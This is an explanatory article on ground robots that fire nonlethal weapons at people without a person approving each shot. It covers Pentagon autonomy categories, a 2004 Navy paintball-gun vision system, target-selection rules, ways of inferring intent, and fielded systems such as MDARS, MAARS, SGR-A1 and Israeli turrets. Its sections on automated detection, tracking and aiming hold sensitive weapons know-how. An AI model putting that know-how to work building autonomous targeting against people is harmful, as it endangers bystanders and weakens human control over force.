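# Ground Robots That Fire Nonlethal Weapons Without Human Approval of Each Shot

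## What does it mean for a ground robot to fire without a human in the loop?

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed vehicle, on wheels, tracks or legs, that carries a weapon. A person can drive it and fire the weapon from a distance, over a radio link or a cable. Onboard software can also do part of this work, including choosing whom to shoot and when. Public debate about such software is mostly about lethal weapons, the "killer robots" that prominent AI researchers have asked the United Nations to ban. But a robot can also pick its target and fire by itself with a weapon that its makers intend to stop or repel people, not to kill them.

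The appeal of autonomy is largely practical. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, drones and ground robots depend on a continuous link to an operator, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. Remote operation also takes a lot of people. The same paper puts the crew behind one strike by a small attack drone in Ukraine at three to six, though a robot that guards a fence may well need fewer. Nonlethal weapons meet a different need by giving a sentry an option between shouting a warning and firing bullets.

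### Six steps at a depot fence

Suppose a robot is parked inside the fence of a military supply depot, and someone starts to climb the fence a little after two in the morning. If the encounter ends in a shot, it passes through six steps first.

1. Detect: a camera or heat sensor registers something moving at the wire.
2. Track: the system follows the shape from one video frame to the next, so that its position stays current.
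3. Identify: the shape turns out to be a person and not a fox, and an intruder and not a soldier of the garrison taking a short cut.
4. Select: this particular person becomes a target.
5. Authorise: someone with the power to do so permits force against that target.
6. Fire: the weapon goes off.

Identifying an intruder is different from selecting them as a target, though the two are easy to confuse. A guard may know that someone is an intruder and still leave them alone, for example because the intruder is a teenager who is already climbing back down.

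People and machines can share out these steps in several ways, and four arrangements matter most.

| Step | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Unsupervised autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person, through the robot's cameras | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Track | Person | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Identify | Person | Robot proposes, person confirms | Robot | Robot |
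| Select | Person | Person | Robot | Robot |
| Authorise | Person, on the spot | Person, on the spot | Person, in advance; a supervisor can stop the robot | Person, in advance; nobody watches |
| Fire | Person | Person or robot | Robot | Robot |

The categories come from US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon bases its own definitions mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The directive covers both lethal and nonlethal force, so a robot that shoots rubber balls by itself counts as an autonomous weapon, just as one that shoots bullets does.

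The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can select targets and engage them "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, and decide when to fire. At the depot, a guard in a control room might tap the climber on a screen. The robot then keeps aiming at the climber and fires when it has a clear line to the thighs. The weapon is semi-autonomous because the guard chose the target, even though the robot pulls the trigger. Per-shot approval likewise means a human decision for each engagement, so a guard who permits three rubber balls at one climber has given it.

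Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific" group, but a model of tank does not. In the fence example, "those three people at the north corner" is a specific group, while "anyone who climbs in after dark" describes a class, so a robot that acts on that description is selecting targets for itself. The line between a specific group and a class is not sharp. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in an online law and security journal, gives the case of a drone swarm sent after a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one. The same question would arise if three climbers dropped from the fence and ran off between the sheds.

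An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon. It selects and engages targets by itself, but a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. If the guard does nothing because she is slow, unsure or looking at another screen, a supervised autonomous robot shoots, whereas a semi-autonomous one holds its fire. The Pentagon has no separate name for an autonomous weapon that nobody watches, but it can be called "unsupervised". The depot's staff would learn of an unsupervised robot's shot afterwards, from a log or from the climber.

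Whether a robot fires without a human in the loop does not depend on how it moves. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon system (mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger), each of which can have its own degree of autonomy. A precision-guided munition flies and detonates by itself, but a person has picked the target. The paper's opposite example is the Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun whose motion detectors find targets automatically but whose trigger is not autonomous. A robot that patrols a depot by itself but leaves the firing to a guard is therefore a self-driving vehicle with a remotely operated weapon.

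These definitions may change. CSIS reports that a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to be public.

### "In", "on" and "out of" the loop

The "loop" is the cycle of taking in a situation, deciding and acting, which military writers often divide into observe, orient, decide and act. With a human in the loop, the cycle cannot finish until a person has done their part. A human on the loop watches the cycle and can interrupt it. With the human out of the loop, the cycle finishes without anyone able to interfere. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones.

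These phrases are serviceable shorthand, but they describe where a person fits in the process, not whether that person exercises any judgment. Suppose the depot robot asks for approval before every shot, and on a windy night it asks forty times, mostly about tarpaulins. By two in the morning the guard may be pressing "approve" before she has properly looked, even though she is still in the loop. An American delegation made this point at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote, it said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any.

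A human can also make considered decisions about force without approving any of the shots. Before nightfall, the depot's commander could limit the robot to the strip inside the fence and to the hours between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. She could allow it to fire at most three rounds, only below the waist, and only at people who have ignored two spoken warnings. She could also order it to stop whenever someone turns back.

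Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose former Pentagon office rewrote the directive, would drop the loop language for autonomous weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" was deliberately left out of the directive. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and people can exercise that judgment before the weapon acts. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it directly. When more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can handle, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, and it engages them faster than any human could. Horowitz counts both the command decision to use the gun to protect the ship and the operator's decision to switch modes as human judgment.

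The Phalanx is a favorable example for Horowitz's argument because it shoots at missiles and aircraft around a ship, where few innocent things look like a target. Horowitz says it is easier to imagine proving such systems against ships and planes than against individual people. He counts an autonomous ground combat tank among the hardest machines to build and test, because of the variety of situations it could meet. A depot fence is a much simpler setting than a battlefield, but a robot guarding it would still be firing at people. "Appropriate" judgment is also an imprecise standard to replace the loop. It has no formal definition, according to Just Security, and the US mission to the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, since the right amount of judgment varies with the setting.

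Firlej and Taeihagh offer a more useful distinction, between direct and indirect control. Direct control is the degree to which the machine depends on a person while it works, including whether the person can override it. Indirect control is the trust people can place in the machine's performance, built through design and testing. The guard with the approve button has direct control, whether or not she uses it well. The commander who sets limits at nightfall relies on indirect control, so her limits are only as effective as the robot's ability to keep to them. A limit such as "below the waist" is of little use if the robot cannot reliably tell where a climber's waist is.

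The same weapon can also be used with or without a human in the loop. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and they can carry out a whole mission by themselves. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage, which puts a human back in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. On a depot robot, that choice might be one setting in a menu. For approvals, the Department of Defense groups weapons that have both modes with autonomous ones, regardless of the current setting.

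### What makes a weapon nonlethal

The Department of Defense defines nonlethal weapons in a separate directive, number 3000.03E, *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013). They are weapons "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate targeted personnel or materiel immediately", while keeping deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage to a minimum. "Materiel" is equipment, such as a vehicle or a drone.

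This definition classifies a weapon by its design and use, not by the result of a given shot, so a rubber ball that kills someone still counts as a nonlethal weapon. The Department of Defense says these weapons lower the probability of death and serious injury but do not, and are not intended to, "eliminate risk of those actions entirely". Some organisations prefer the term "less-lethal" for that reason.

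The directive defines incapacitating a target as disabling, inhibiting or degrading one or more of its functions, so a weapon that only makes someone's eyes water can qualify. The effects should be reversible, meaning the target can return to its earlier functioning, and reversibility is usually measured by the time and effort recovery takes. The directive defines a permanent injury as bodily damage that restricts a person's work or other activities for the rest of their life, so a broken wrist that heals would not count.

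Most nonlethal weapons that a robot might carry for use against people fall into five kinds, which have very different effects on the person targeted.

Impact projectiles include rubber and plastic bullets, sponge-tipped rounds and small fabric bags of shot. The pain of the blunt impact makes people stop or back away. A round that hits the thigh leaves a bruise, but the head, neck, eyes and abdomen are far more vulnerable. Some early rubber bullets were so hard to use safely that soldiers were supposed to bounce them off the ground first.

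Irritants work on the eyes and airways. CS (the common tear gas) and pepper spray (whose active ingredient comes from chilli peppers) cause burning, streaming eyes and coughing. Pepper spray does little unless it reaches the eyes, nose or mouth. Some launchers fire capsules of pepper powder that burst on impact, adding an irritant to the blow of a projectile.

Taser-type devices shoot two small darts on wires and pass a current between them. The current makes the person's muscles contract, so they lose control of their movements and often fall. A fall from the top of a fence may be more dangerous than the current.

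Sound weapons are loudspeakers that send a spoken warning or a piercing tone in a narrow, very loud beam. The tone is unpleasant at a distance and painful close up, where it can also damage hearing. Weapons that use light, such as powerful lamps and the lasers known as dazzlers, overwhelm a person's vision so that they cannot aim or see where they are going. The effect normally fades, though a strong enough laser can injure the eye. The US military has also developed a beam that heats the skin to about 54 °C in as little as two seconds, so that the pain makes people flee.

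Projectiles apply kinetic force, which is force by physical impact, while sound, light and heat beams are non-kinetic. This distinction, along with whether the target is a person or equipment, helps determine which autonomous weapons need approval from the Pentagon's top officials.

### Advance authority, without approval of the shot

At nightfall, the depot commander activates the robot with the limits described above. Its launcher holds rubber projectiles, and she has authorised it in advance to fire these nonlethal munitions at anyone who meets the conditions. From then on, the robot detects, tracks, identifies and selects people and fires at them without human approval of each shot. A guard may be watching the video feed with a stop button at hand, or the control room may be empty. In either case, when someone climbs over the fence, nobody decides whether to shoot that particular person.

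Several related cases raise different questions. A robot that jams an intruding drone acts against equipment rather than people. A robot that carries a rifle instead of the launcher is a lethal autonomous weapon. A robot that waits for the guard to tap the screen has per-shot approval, even if she barely looks before tapping.

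## How does a robot aim and fire a nonlethal weapon by itself?

The best-documented early attempt is a paintball gun that engineers at a US Navy laboratory in San Diego fitted to a motorised mount in the early 2000s. *A Vision System for an Unmanned, Non-lethal Weapon* (Kogut and Drymon, 2004) describes its hardware, software and first tests. The gun could stand alone or ride on a robot, and the paintballs stood in for the munition a real system might carry. Its computer was a Pentium III, so its performance doesn't show what a robot could do today. But the paper describes every stage of data processing from camera to gun, so readers can work out what information about a person reached the weapon.

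Soldiers are often reluctant to use nonlethal weapons, Kogut and Drymon write, because carrying one makes it harder to respond with deadly force if an encounter turns dangerous. The engineers paired these weapons with robots because a robot keeps the soldier at a safe distance, which makes it less risky to try the nonlethal weapon first.

### From moving pixels to a target

The camera films a curved mirror that reflects the full circle around the gun, out to about 25 m. The software first learns what this scene looks like when nothing is happening. For every pixel, it keeps a running average of the red, green and blue values and a measure of how much each value normally varies. Slow or lasting changes, such as fading daylight or a moved chair, gradually become part of the background.

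Next, the software marks a pixel as moving if any of its three colour values lies three or more standard deviations from its average in that background. For example, if the red value of a pixel showing a fence averages 100 with a standard deviation of 4, the software marks the pixel as moving when the red value is 88 or lower, or 112 or higher.

Camera noise often crosses that threshold. If random camera errors followed a bell curve, about 0.27% of readings would cross it by chance. With three independent colour values for each of the image's 76,800 pixels, there would be about 600 false marks in every frame. The software therefore removes isolated specks and treats each remaining connected patch as one object. Two people whose patches touch become a single object, and someone who stands still long enough should fade into the background, as the chair does.

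To follow an object, the software records its size, colour and rough shape, which it approximates as an ellipse. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating positions from noisy measurements, uses the object's past movement to predict where it will be in the next frame. The software treats a new patch as the same object if it lies within the area the object could have reached and its size, colour and shape are similar enough. It measures similarity relative to how much each feature usually varies, so a small change in size matters less for an object whose size often changes.

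Two soldiers in the same uniform have nearly the same size, colour and shape, so the software may swap their tracks if they cross paths. A robot that fires only at people who have ignored warnings could then assign one person's record of ignoring them to the other, and fire at the wrong person.

The software produces a list of moving objects with their positions and velocities. Of the six steps in the depot fence example, it has completed detecting and tracking, and it goes straight to selecting without identifying anything. It represents a climber, a fox and a loose tarpaulin alike, as moving ellipses. The image has too little detail to support much more than this, because the mirror squeezes a 360-degree view into a ring with about two pixels per degree at best. At 20 m, a person half a metre wide is about three pixels across, and a face is about one.

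### Four rules for choosing among several people

If only one object is moving, selection is trivial. For scenes with several, Kogut and Drymon programmed four alternative rules:

1. Pick the object closest to the gun.
2. Pick the object closest to a position that someone has set in advance.
3. Pick the fastest object.
4. Pick the object that requires the least movement of the gun.

Suppose that a climber is clinging to the depot fence 18 m from the gun, a soldier from the garrison is walking past at 6 m, and a teenager is running back to the gap she came in through. If the gun targets the closest object, it will aim at the soldier. If it targets the fastest, it will aim at the teenager, who is already leaving, as a guard would want. Under the least-movement rule, it will aim at whoever is nearest its current line of fire, which may be the person standing next to someone it has just hit.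 If it targets whoever is nearest a set position at the fence, it will aim at the climber, but on another night it would aim at a worker mending the wire.

All four rules depend only on geometry, not on what a person is doing, carrying or trying to do. They would be reasonable where everything that moves is a proper target and the only problem is the order in which to engage. Kogut and Drymon treat the choice of rule as largely dependent on the application, which leaves the user to make sure that the place meets those conditions. The set-position rule allows the most human judgment, since a commander can choose a spot that only an intruder should approach. But she chooses it before nightfall, and the quality of her choice depends on how well she knows who uses that corner of the depot.

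### Who fired the gun, and how well it worked

Kogut and Drymon describe the gun as in initial development and not yet rigorously tested. They ran the tracking software on recorded video and compared its output with positions people had worked out by hand. They tested only at ranges under 20 m and judged the tracking good enough for accurate fire at those distances, but they published no error rates, and nobody had yet fired the gun at a moving target. Their example images show three people in a cluttered laboratory, an easier setting than a fence in wind and rain.

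The camera also had to be calibrated unless every target stood on flat ground. Software that assumed flat ground would misjudge the distance to a climber two metres up the wire.

The paper is inconsistent about whether a person fires the gun. According to its abstract, the vision system handles every aspect of gun control in the fully autonomous mode. In the body, the system only chooses a target and aims in that mode, and a person arms and fires the gun remotely "for safety purposes", although the paper describes this human control as optional and dependent on the application. The abstract also presents a mode in which the user clicks on a target and the gun aims at it, but the body describes this as the next stage of the work.

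The gun as described in the main text therefore still needed a person to approve each shot. Removing this approval step would have required only a connection between the aiming software and the trigger, not better perception. Once a robot can aim by itself, making it fire by itself is technically easier than making sure that its target is someone it should shoot.

In a 2005 follow-up (abstract published by SPIE, an optical-engineering society), the laboratory gave people back the choice of target as well. It had two working prototypes, one that found targets by their motion and one that found them by their appearance. In both, operators selected the target, armed the weapon and fired it.

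The laboratory tried the appearance method on ROBART III, a research robot with a six-barrelled air gun that shot darts or small steel balls. In *A Pictorial History of the Code 717 Unmanned Systems Group*, Everett (2016) recounts how engineers trained its software to recognise soda cans from labelled video frames. In one demonstration, the robot searched for a wooden box, zoomed in, found a can inside it and steered a laser spot onto the can. It then fired under an operator's supervision. Everett notes that the aiming worked under ideal laboratory conditions. A person is a harder target than a soda can, because a person may run away, surrender or be a member of the garrison.

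ROBART III shows how engineers can keep the trigger separate from the software that aims. A switch on the robot physically cut the power to the trigger. The firing circuit needed two different electrical signals at once, so a computer restart was unlikely to fire the gun. Emergency stops on the robot and at the control station also disabled the weapon. These measures guard against accidental shots, but not against a deliberate shot at the wrong person. According to *toughest drone defended* (2005), a reply on the website Military.com, the robot was a laboratory prototype and its weapon was for demonstration only.

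### The case for letting the robot aim

The Navy engineers wanted automation because remote control worked badly. In *Less-Lethal Payloads for Robotic and Automated Response Systems*, a 2008 handbook chapter, Everett, Kogut and colleagues blame communication delays, poor awareness of the robot's surroundings and the burden on the operator. They argue that adding a weapon makes performance unacceptable in all but the simplest cases. Everett's history gives the example of an operator with separate joysticks for driving, the camera and the gun, who has little chance of hitting a moving target. The laboratory first addressed this by linking the three, so that the camera followed the gun, or the gun followed the camera, and the robot turned when either reached the end of its travel.

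Delay is the easiest of these problems to put into numbers. Kogut and Drymon report that video over an ordinary wireless link arrived a few tenths of a second late, with no guarantee that the delay would stay that short. Take a delay of 0.3 seconds and a person running at 5 metres per second:

distance moved = speed × delay = 5 m/s × 0.3 s = 1.5 m

The operator is aiming about three body widths behind the runner, and the shot may hit someone running close behind. For a person walking at 1.4 m/s, the error is about 0.4 m, enough for a shot aimed at the middle of the body to narrowly miss. The real error is larger because the operator takes time to react and the command takes time to reach the robot.

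Running the software on the robot avoids the delay of the radio link, but the projectile still takes time to reach its target. A paintball typically leaves the gun at about 90 m/s, so it needs at least 0.17 seconds to cover 15 m, and the runner moves another 0.8 m in that time. Kogut and Drymon thought the gun would rarely need to aim ahead of a target, since the vision system updated fast enough to keep up with most people and vehicles. Fast updates are a good reason to expect the gun to stay pointed at a runner, but they are weaker evidence that the paintball will hit, because the runner keeps moving after the shot. Live fire at moving targets would have shown how often the paintballs hit.

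The engineers who made these arguments were building the automation, and remote control has improved since. Drone pilots in Ukraine now steer explosives into moving vehicles over a video link. But the basic point about delay still holds, and the Navy has continued to automate aiming. Its Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA) describes a system that detects and tracks targets for direct-fire guns so that operators can engage them faster. Navy SBIR's *Non-Lethal Payloads for Long-range Intermediate Force Capabilities on Small Tactical Vehicles*, a call for proposals from small firms, includes automated fire control among the technologies to integrate on small vehicles, including ground robots.

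But delay is mainly a reason to automate aiming, not firing. In the depot's semi-autonomous arrangement, the guard no longer has to aim using a delayed picture. Kogut and Drymon recommend their click-to-aim design for this reason. They add that it leaves the decision to arm and fire entirely to people, which they consider important in many applications.

The delay still poses some risk, because the guard decides from an image that is 0.3 seconds old, and a colleague might step into the line of fire in that time. The robot's software could block a shot whenever a second person appears in front of the launcher, without having any authority to start shooting. A lost radio link is a better argument for autonomy, because a robot that waits for a guard's click then can't fire at all. How much that matters depends on what is behind the fence and how soon a human guard can get there.

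### What software can recognise now

Current software can identify what it sees, which the paintball gun could not do. Neural networks trained on large collections of labelled images pick out people, vehicles and many everyday objects in ordinary video. Related software marks the positions of a person's shoulders, hips and knees. An ellipse doesn't show where a person's waist is, but a machine can use these positions to follow an instruction such as "below the waist", at least while the hips are in view.

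Good results on clear images do not guarantee good results at a fence at night, where a climber may be half hidden by a post, wearing a heavy coat, and holding either a phone or a pistol. Before trusting the robot, the depot would need to test its image recognition with its own camera, at night and in bad weather, on people who are climbing, crouching and falling.

Intent is harder to detect than a knee because it isn't visible. DARPA's *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy* describes a Pentagon research programme, URSA, that aimed to tell hostile people from civilians in cities. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) reported that URSA's drones and sensors would measure how people responded to natural or deliberately created stimuli, and that software would help deduce intent from the responses. A loudspeaker warning is one such stimulus. The depot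 commander relied on the same idea when she limited the robot's targets to people who had ignored two spoken warnings.

In Nextgov/FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Philip Root of DARPA said he preferred to see URSA as a way to let noncombatants leave rather than a way to find targets. He said that someone who ignores several warnings is not necessarily a target but has "failed a number of tests". Yet he also suggested that anyone who remained after every opportunity to leave would have hostile intent. That goes too far, since people also stay because they are deaf, drunk or injured, don't understand the language, or are looking for a child.

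When hostile people are rare, even a fairly good test of intent can be wrong about most of the people who fail it. As an invented example, suppose that 200 people come close to the depot fence at night over a year, and that four of them are hostile. If 90% of the hostile people and 10% of the others ignore a warning, then on average 3.6 hostile people and 19.6 harmless ones fail the test, so fewer than one in six of those who fail are hostile.

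A second warning helps less than it seems to, because a deaf person who misses the first will also miss the second. Two warnings would cut the harmless group from about 20 people to two only if each failure were a matter of chance. Flashing a light or repeating the message in another language would help more than playing the same recording again.

A commander can avoid part of the problem by basing the conditions for firing on what people do instead of what they intend. A camera can check whether someone is inside the wire and whether they have turned back. That may be enough for most cases if the weapon is meant only to drive trespassers away. The difficult cases are those in which a human guard would hold fire, such as when the person is giving up, is a child, or has their face in the line of fire.

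People surrender in different ways. Software that locates wrists and shoulders can detect raised arms, but a person climbing a fence also has raised arms. A wounded person may be unable to raise their arms, and someone else may surrender by dropping a crowbar and sitting down. To tell these cases apart, the software has to consider the sequence of events and often what the person is saying, as well as their pose in a single frame.

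Estimating age from a camera image is difficult because the image shows little facial detail. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view captures a face at 20 m about 27 pixels wide, up from a single pixel in 2004. That is still a small image, and a hood or darkness can make it useless. Even a sharp portrait often can't show whether someone is 17 or 19. Height is a poor substitute because many teenagers are taller than many adults.

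Keeping a projectile away from the face depends on timing as well as recognition. Suppose the robot aims at a climber's thigh from 15 m, and he lets go of the fence just as the camera captures the frame used for aiming. With remote aiming, he falls about 1.1 m during the 0.3-second delay and the 0.17-second flight. That is roughly the distance from thigh to face, so the ball could hit him in the head. Automatic aiming is clearly safer in this case, because with almost no delay he falls only about 14 cm before the ball arrives. But at 40 m, even with instant aiming and the same muzzle speed, the flight takes at least 0.44 seconds and he falls almost a metre. The robot would have to predict the fall before it fired, or not shoot at that range whenever someone is on the fence.

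## Which armed ground robots exist, and who fires their weapons?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a ground robot in service that fired a nonlethal weapon at a person without human approval of the shot. Soldiers and police have used remote-controlled machines, some of which aim themselves, to fire tear gas and other nonlethal weapons, but in the best-documented cases a person decided to fire.

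Armies rarely publish firing logs, so most public knowledge about who fires these weapons comes from manufacturers, officials and occasional visitors. The last column of the table shows which of these sources described who fires each weapon. The South Korean gun and the Israeli turrets are fixed in place, and Bullfrog is a gun mount for existing vehicles, but all three use the kind of targeting software that a robot could carry.

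| System | Year | Weapon | What it does by itself | Who fires | Status | Source on firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDARS (US) | 2010 (Nevada), 2014 (Marine exercise) | None in Nevada; pepper and marking pellets in a demonstration | Patrols, detects; armed version also aims | Robot, on a guard's command | Unarmed in service; armed in trials | Visitor to the laboratory |
| SWORDS (US) | 2005 | Machine gun | Very little | Operator | A few in Iraq; discontinued | Maker, trade press |
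| MAARS (US) | 2008 | Dazzler, nonlethal and explosive grenades, machine gun | No automatic targeting reported | Operator, by hand | Army and Marine trials | Maker |
| Guardium (Israel) | 2000s | Lethal and nonlethal options | Drives set routes, points cameras | Not established | Programme ended in 2016; vehicles stayed in service | None found |
| SGR-A1 (South Korea, fixed) | 2006 | Machine gun, grenade launcher, rubber bullets | Detects, tracks, challenges | Disputed | Reportedly at the border | Maker, contradicted by an outside study |
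| Hebron and Al-Aroub turrets (Israel, fixed) | 2022 | Tear gas, stun grenades, sponge rounds | Tracks, aims, times the shot | Soldier selects the target and presses a button | Pilot; used on people | News agency, maker |
| RT-G (China) | 2024–26 | Net gun, tear gas, sound | Said to recognise suspects and respond | Probably a remote operator | Police trial | Press, partly from video |
| Bullfrog (US) | Current | Machine gun | Finds, identifies, tracks, aims | Operator approves | Army and Navy use; Marine prototype | Maker |
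| CODiAQ (US) | 2026 | 40 mm launcher, 12-gauge gun | Walks, navigates, detects targets, computes aim | Not stated outright | Cleared for operational tests | Maker and official, through the press |
| DARPA trial, Fort Knox (US) | 2025 | Simulated rocket | Drives, detects | Person | Experiment | DARPA |

### MDARS, a patrol robot that sometimes carried a pepper gun

The Mobile Detection Assessment Response System (MDARS), a diesel-powered vehicle that patrols a site by itself, is the closest real counterpart to the depot robot. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, deployed the first of three at its Nevada site in October 2010. According to NNSA's *New Robots Improve Security While Reducing Costs* (2010), the robot drives random routes and shows an operator live video of any intruder it finds. The operator assesses the situation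 and can talk to the person through the robot's loudspeaker.

The MDARS robots at the Nevada nuclear site had no weapons. Popular Science's *Nevada Nuclear Site Hires Autonomous Robotic Sentries To Provide Security* (2010) notes that human guards still had to deal with any breach, and that MDARS had "apparently" carried weapons in earlier tests. The agency expected the robots to save $6 million on towers, cameras and buried cables, and another $1 million a year in running costs. All the savings would come from patrolling and watching, so the site had no financial need to arm the robots.

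An armed version existed at the San Diego laboratory that built the paintball gun. eecue's *SPAWAR*, an undated account by a photographer who toured the laboratory for Wired, describes air guns that fired finned pellets. Some pellets marked a target and others released pepper spray on contact. Once a guard had identified someone as an intruder, the robot aimed its guns at them and ordered them to stay put. On command, it would fire a warning shot at their feet and then, if they ignored it, shoot them.

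Read literally, the account means that one command released both shots. The guard had chosen the target, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. But it is unclear who judged whether the intruder had ignored the warning shot. If the robot did, the guard authorized the second shot before there was a justification for it. The robot might then treat an intruder who jumped back from a pellet at his feet as disobeying the order to stay still. Bart Everett, the laboratory's technical director for robotics, assured the visitor that operators strictly controlled the weapons. This supports the view that a person had to start the firing, but leaves unclear whether anyone could stop the second shot.

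The Marines later tried an armed MDARS on an airfield. Wu (2014), in *SPAWAR system provides security for Marines*, reports that two of the robots guarded the airfield during an exercise at Twentynine Palms, California, one with weapons of an unspecified type and one without. The robots detected enemy movements and alerted an operator. ExecutiveGov quotes the project manager as saying the operator can then "come back to the control station" and decide what to do. The operator can be away from the station only because the robot waits for that decision. If the same robot fired by itself, it would be an unsupervised weapon whenever the operator was away.

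### SWORDS and MAARS

Foster-Miller made SWORDS by adding a machine gun to a bomb-disposal robot. *Combat Robot Ready for Limelight*, an article in the magazine of AFCEA, an armed forces communications association, calls it the first armed ground robot the US Army experimented with. The robot was top-heavy, and its gun could turn only 20 degrees from straight ahead.

Special operations units tried SWORDS in 2005 but returned it because it lacked an Army safety release, according to Seffers in *Robots Arming for Combat Duty*. Three of the robots later went to Baghdad with the 3rd Infantry Division. Bob Quinn told Seffers that these robots "saved lives", but he was a vice president at their manufacturer, QinetiQ North America, which had absorbed Foster-Miller. SWORDS was a remotely operated lethal weapon, so its use in Iraq provides little evidence about robots that fire nonlethal weapons without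 human approval of each shot.

Its successor, MAARS, is more relevant because it carries both nonlethal and lethal weapons. It weighs about 160 kg with ammunition and has a machine gun with 450 rounds, a dazzler, a loudspeaker with a siren, and four tubes for 40 mm grenades. The grenades can be sponge rounds, tear gas or high explosive, and soldiers load each tube separately. An operator facing a crowd at a gate could therefore move from a spoken warning to a sponge round and then to bullets without changing robots. QinetiQ's *MAARS® weaponized robot* advertises this range of options as a way to follow the rules of engagement.

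QinetiQ also says that MAARS operates only while it receives coded instructions from its operator. That alone does not rule out automatic firing, because an instruction could switch on an automatic mode. Clearer evidence comes from Charles Dean, who ran the programme at Foster-Miller. He told AFCEA that soldiers could drive the robot by voice but had to enter every firing command by hand, even though the engineers had added voice control so that soldiers could keep their hands on their own weapons.

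At the time of Seffers's article, the Army's safety testers had cleared MAARS to use five types of nonlethal grenade but had not yet approved its machine gun or explosive grenades. Quinn said three Army units were preparing to take the robot to Afghanistan to guard bases. The Army had no armed ground robots deployed at that point. The episode shows that a nonlethal weapon can make it easier to arm a robot, but an operator controlled both kinds of weapon, so it isn't evidence that anyone was more willing to let the robot fire by itself.

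The trials also exposed practical problems with using robots as sentries. Soldiers learned to sneak up behind unattended robots and flip them over or throw a blanket over the cameras. Lt. Col. Matt England, who worked on soldier requirements at Fort Benning, pointed out that whoever controls the robot can't use their own weapon at the same time, and that a squad may have to protect the robot as well. Automatic firing might free the operator's hands, but it wouldn't help a robot whose cameras are covered.

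### Guardium and the SGR-A1

Guardium is an Israeli patrol vehicle about the size of a jeep, which the army has used along the Gaza border. It can carry lethal and nonlethal weapons. In its autonomous mode, it follows programmed routes, avoids obstacles and turns its cameras toward anything that comes within range. These functions don't show whether a human fires the weapons mounted on it, so Guardium is weak evidence for autonomous firing, lethal or nonlethal.

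South Korea's SGR-A1 is a stronger candidate, at least as described. Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed this fixed sentry gun for the border with North Korea, where it treats anyone who enters the demilitarised zone as an enemy. It detects and tracks the person and prompts them for an access code. If they don't say the right one, it can reportedly sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use its other weapons. If it fired the rubber bullets by itself, it would be very similar to the robot at the depot fence.

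Sources disagree about whether Samsung Techwin's sentry robot can fire without a human operator. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic mode, in which the robot fires, and a manual mode, in which a soldier does. In 2010, a Samsung Techwin spokesman denied this, saying that the robots watched automatically but could not automatically fire at the people or objects they detected. Firlej and Taeihagh also classify the trigger as not autonomous.

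The company knows its product best, but it also had an interest in denying that it sold a killer robot. The two accounts may describe different things, if the hardware had an automatic mode that the delivered guns lacked or that the army kept switched off. South Korea has classified much of the project, including how many guns it deployed, so outsiders can't easily check. Even if the automatic mode exists, the gun may never have fired a rubber bullet at someone without a human choosing the target.

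### The Israeli turrets in the West Bank

The best-documented use of software-aimed nonlethal weapons on people is from two places in the West Bank. In 2022 the Israeli army mounted twin turrets on a guard tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp and also installed the weapons in Hebron. The Associated Press article *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* reports that the weapons can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Witnesses said the Al-Aroub turrets had fired gas or sponge rounds at young protesters who were throwing stones and firebombs at soldiers.

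Soldiers fire them from inside a guard tower by picking a target and pressing a button. Michal Mor, the chief executive of the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said that a person selects both the target and the munition. By her account, soldiers can follow one person in a crowd and lock the turret onto a part of the body, and the system then fires only after accounting for wind, distance and velocity. As in the depot's semi-autonomous arrangement, the software times the shot after a person has chosen the target.

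Residents said the guns fired without warning and were "even faster than the soldiers". Their accounts are consistent with automatic aiming, but someone in the street can't see whether a soldier pressed a button. The accounts are good evidence that the army used the turrets on people, but the Associated Press report and Mor's statement are better evidence about who fired them.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard with tear gas than with a sponge round. Residents said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, and a shopkeeper described keeping his doors and windows shut. A soldier may have picked a stone-thrower on the screen, but the gas also reached people in their homes. The army argues that the system lets soldiers aim at less sensitive parts of the body and avoid bystanders. This is plausible for a projectile that hits one person, but not for gas that spreads through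 a camp. The army gave no figures for misses or injuries.

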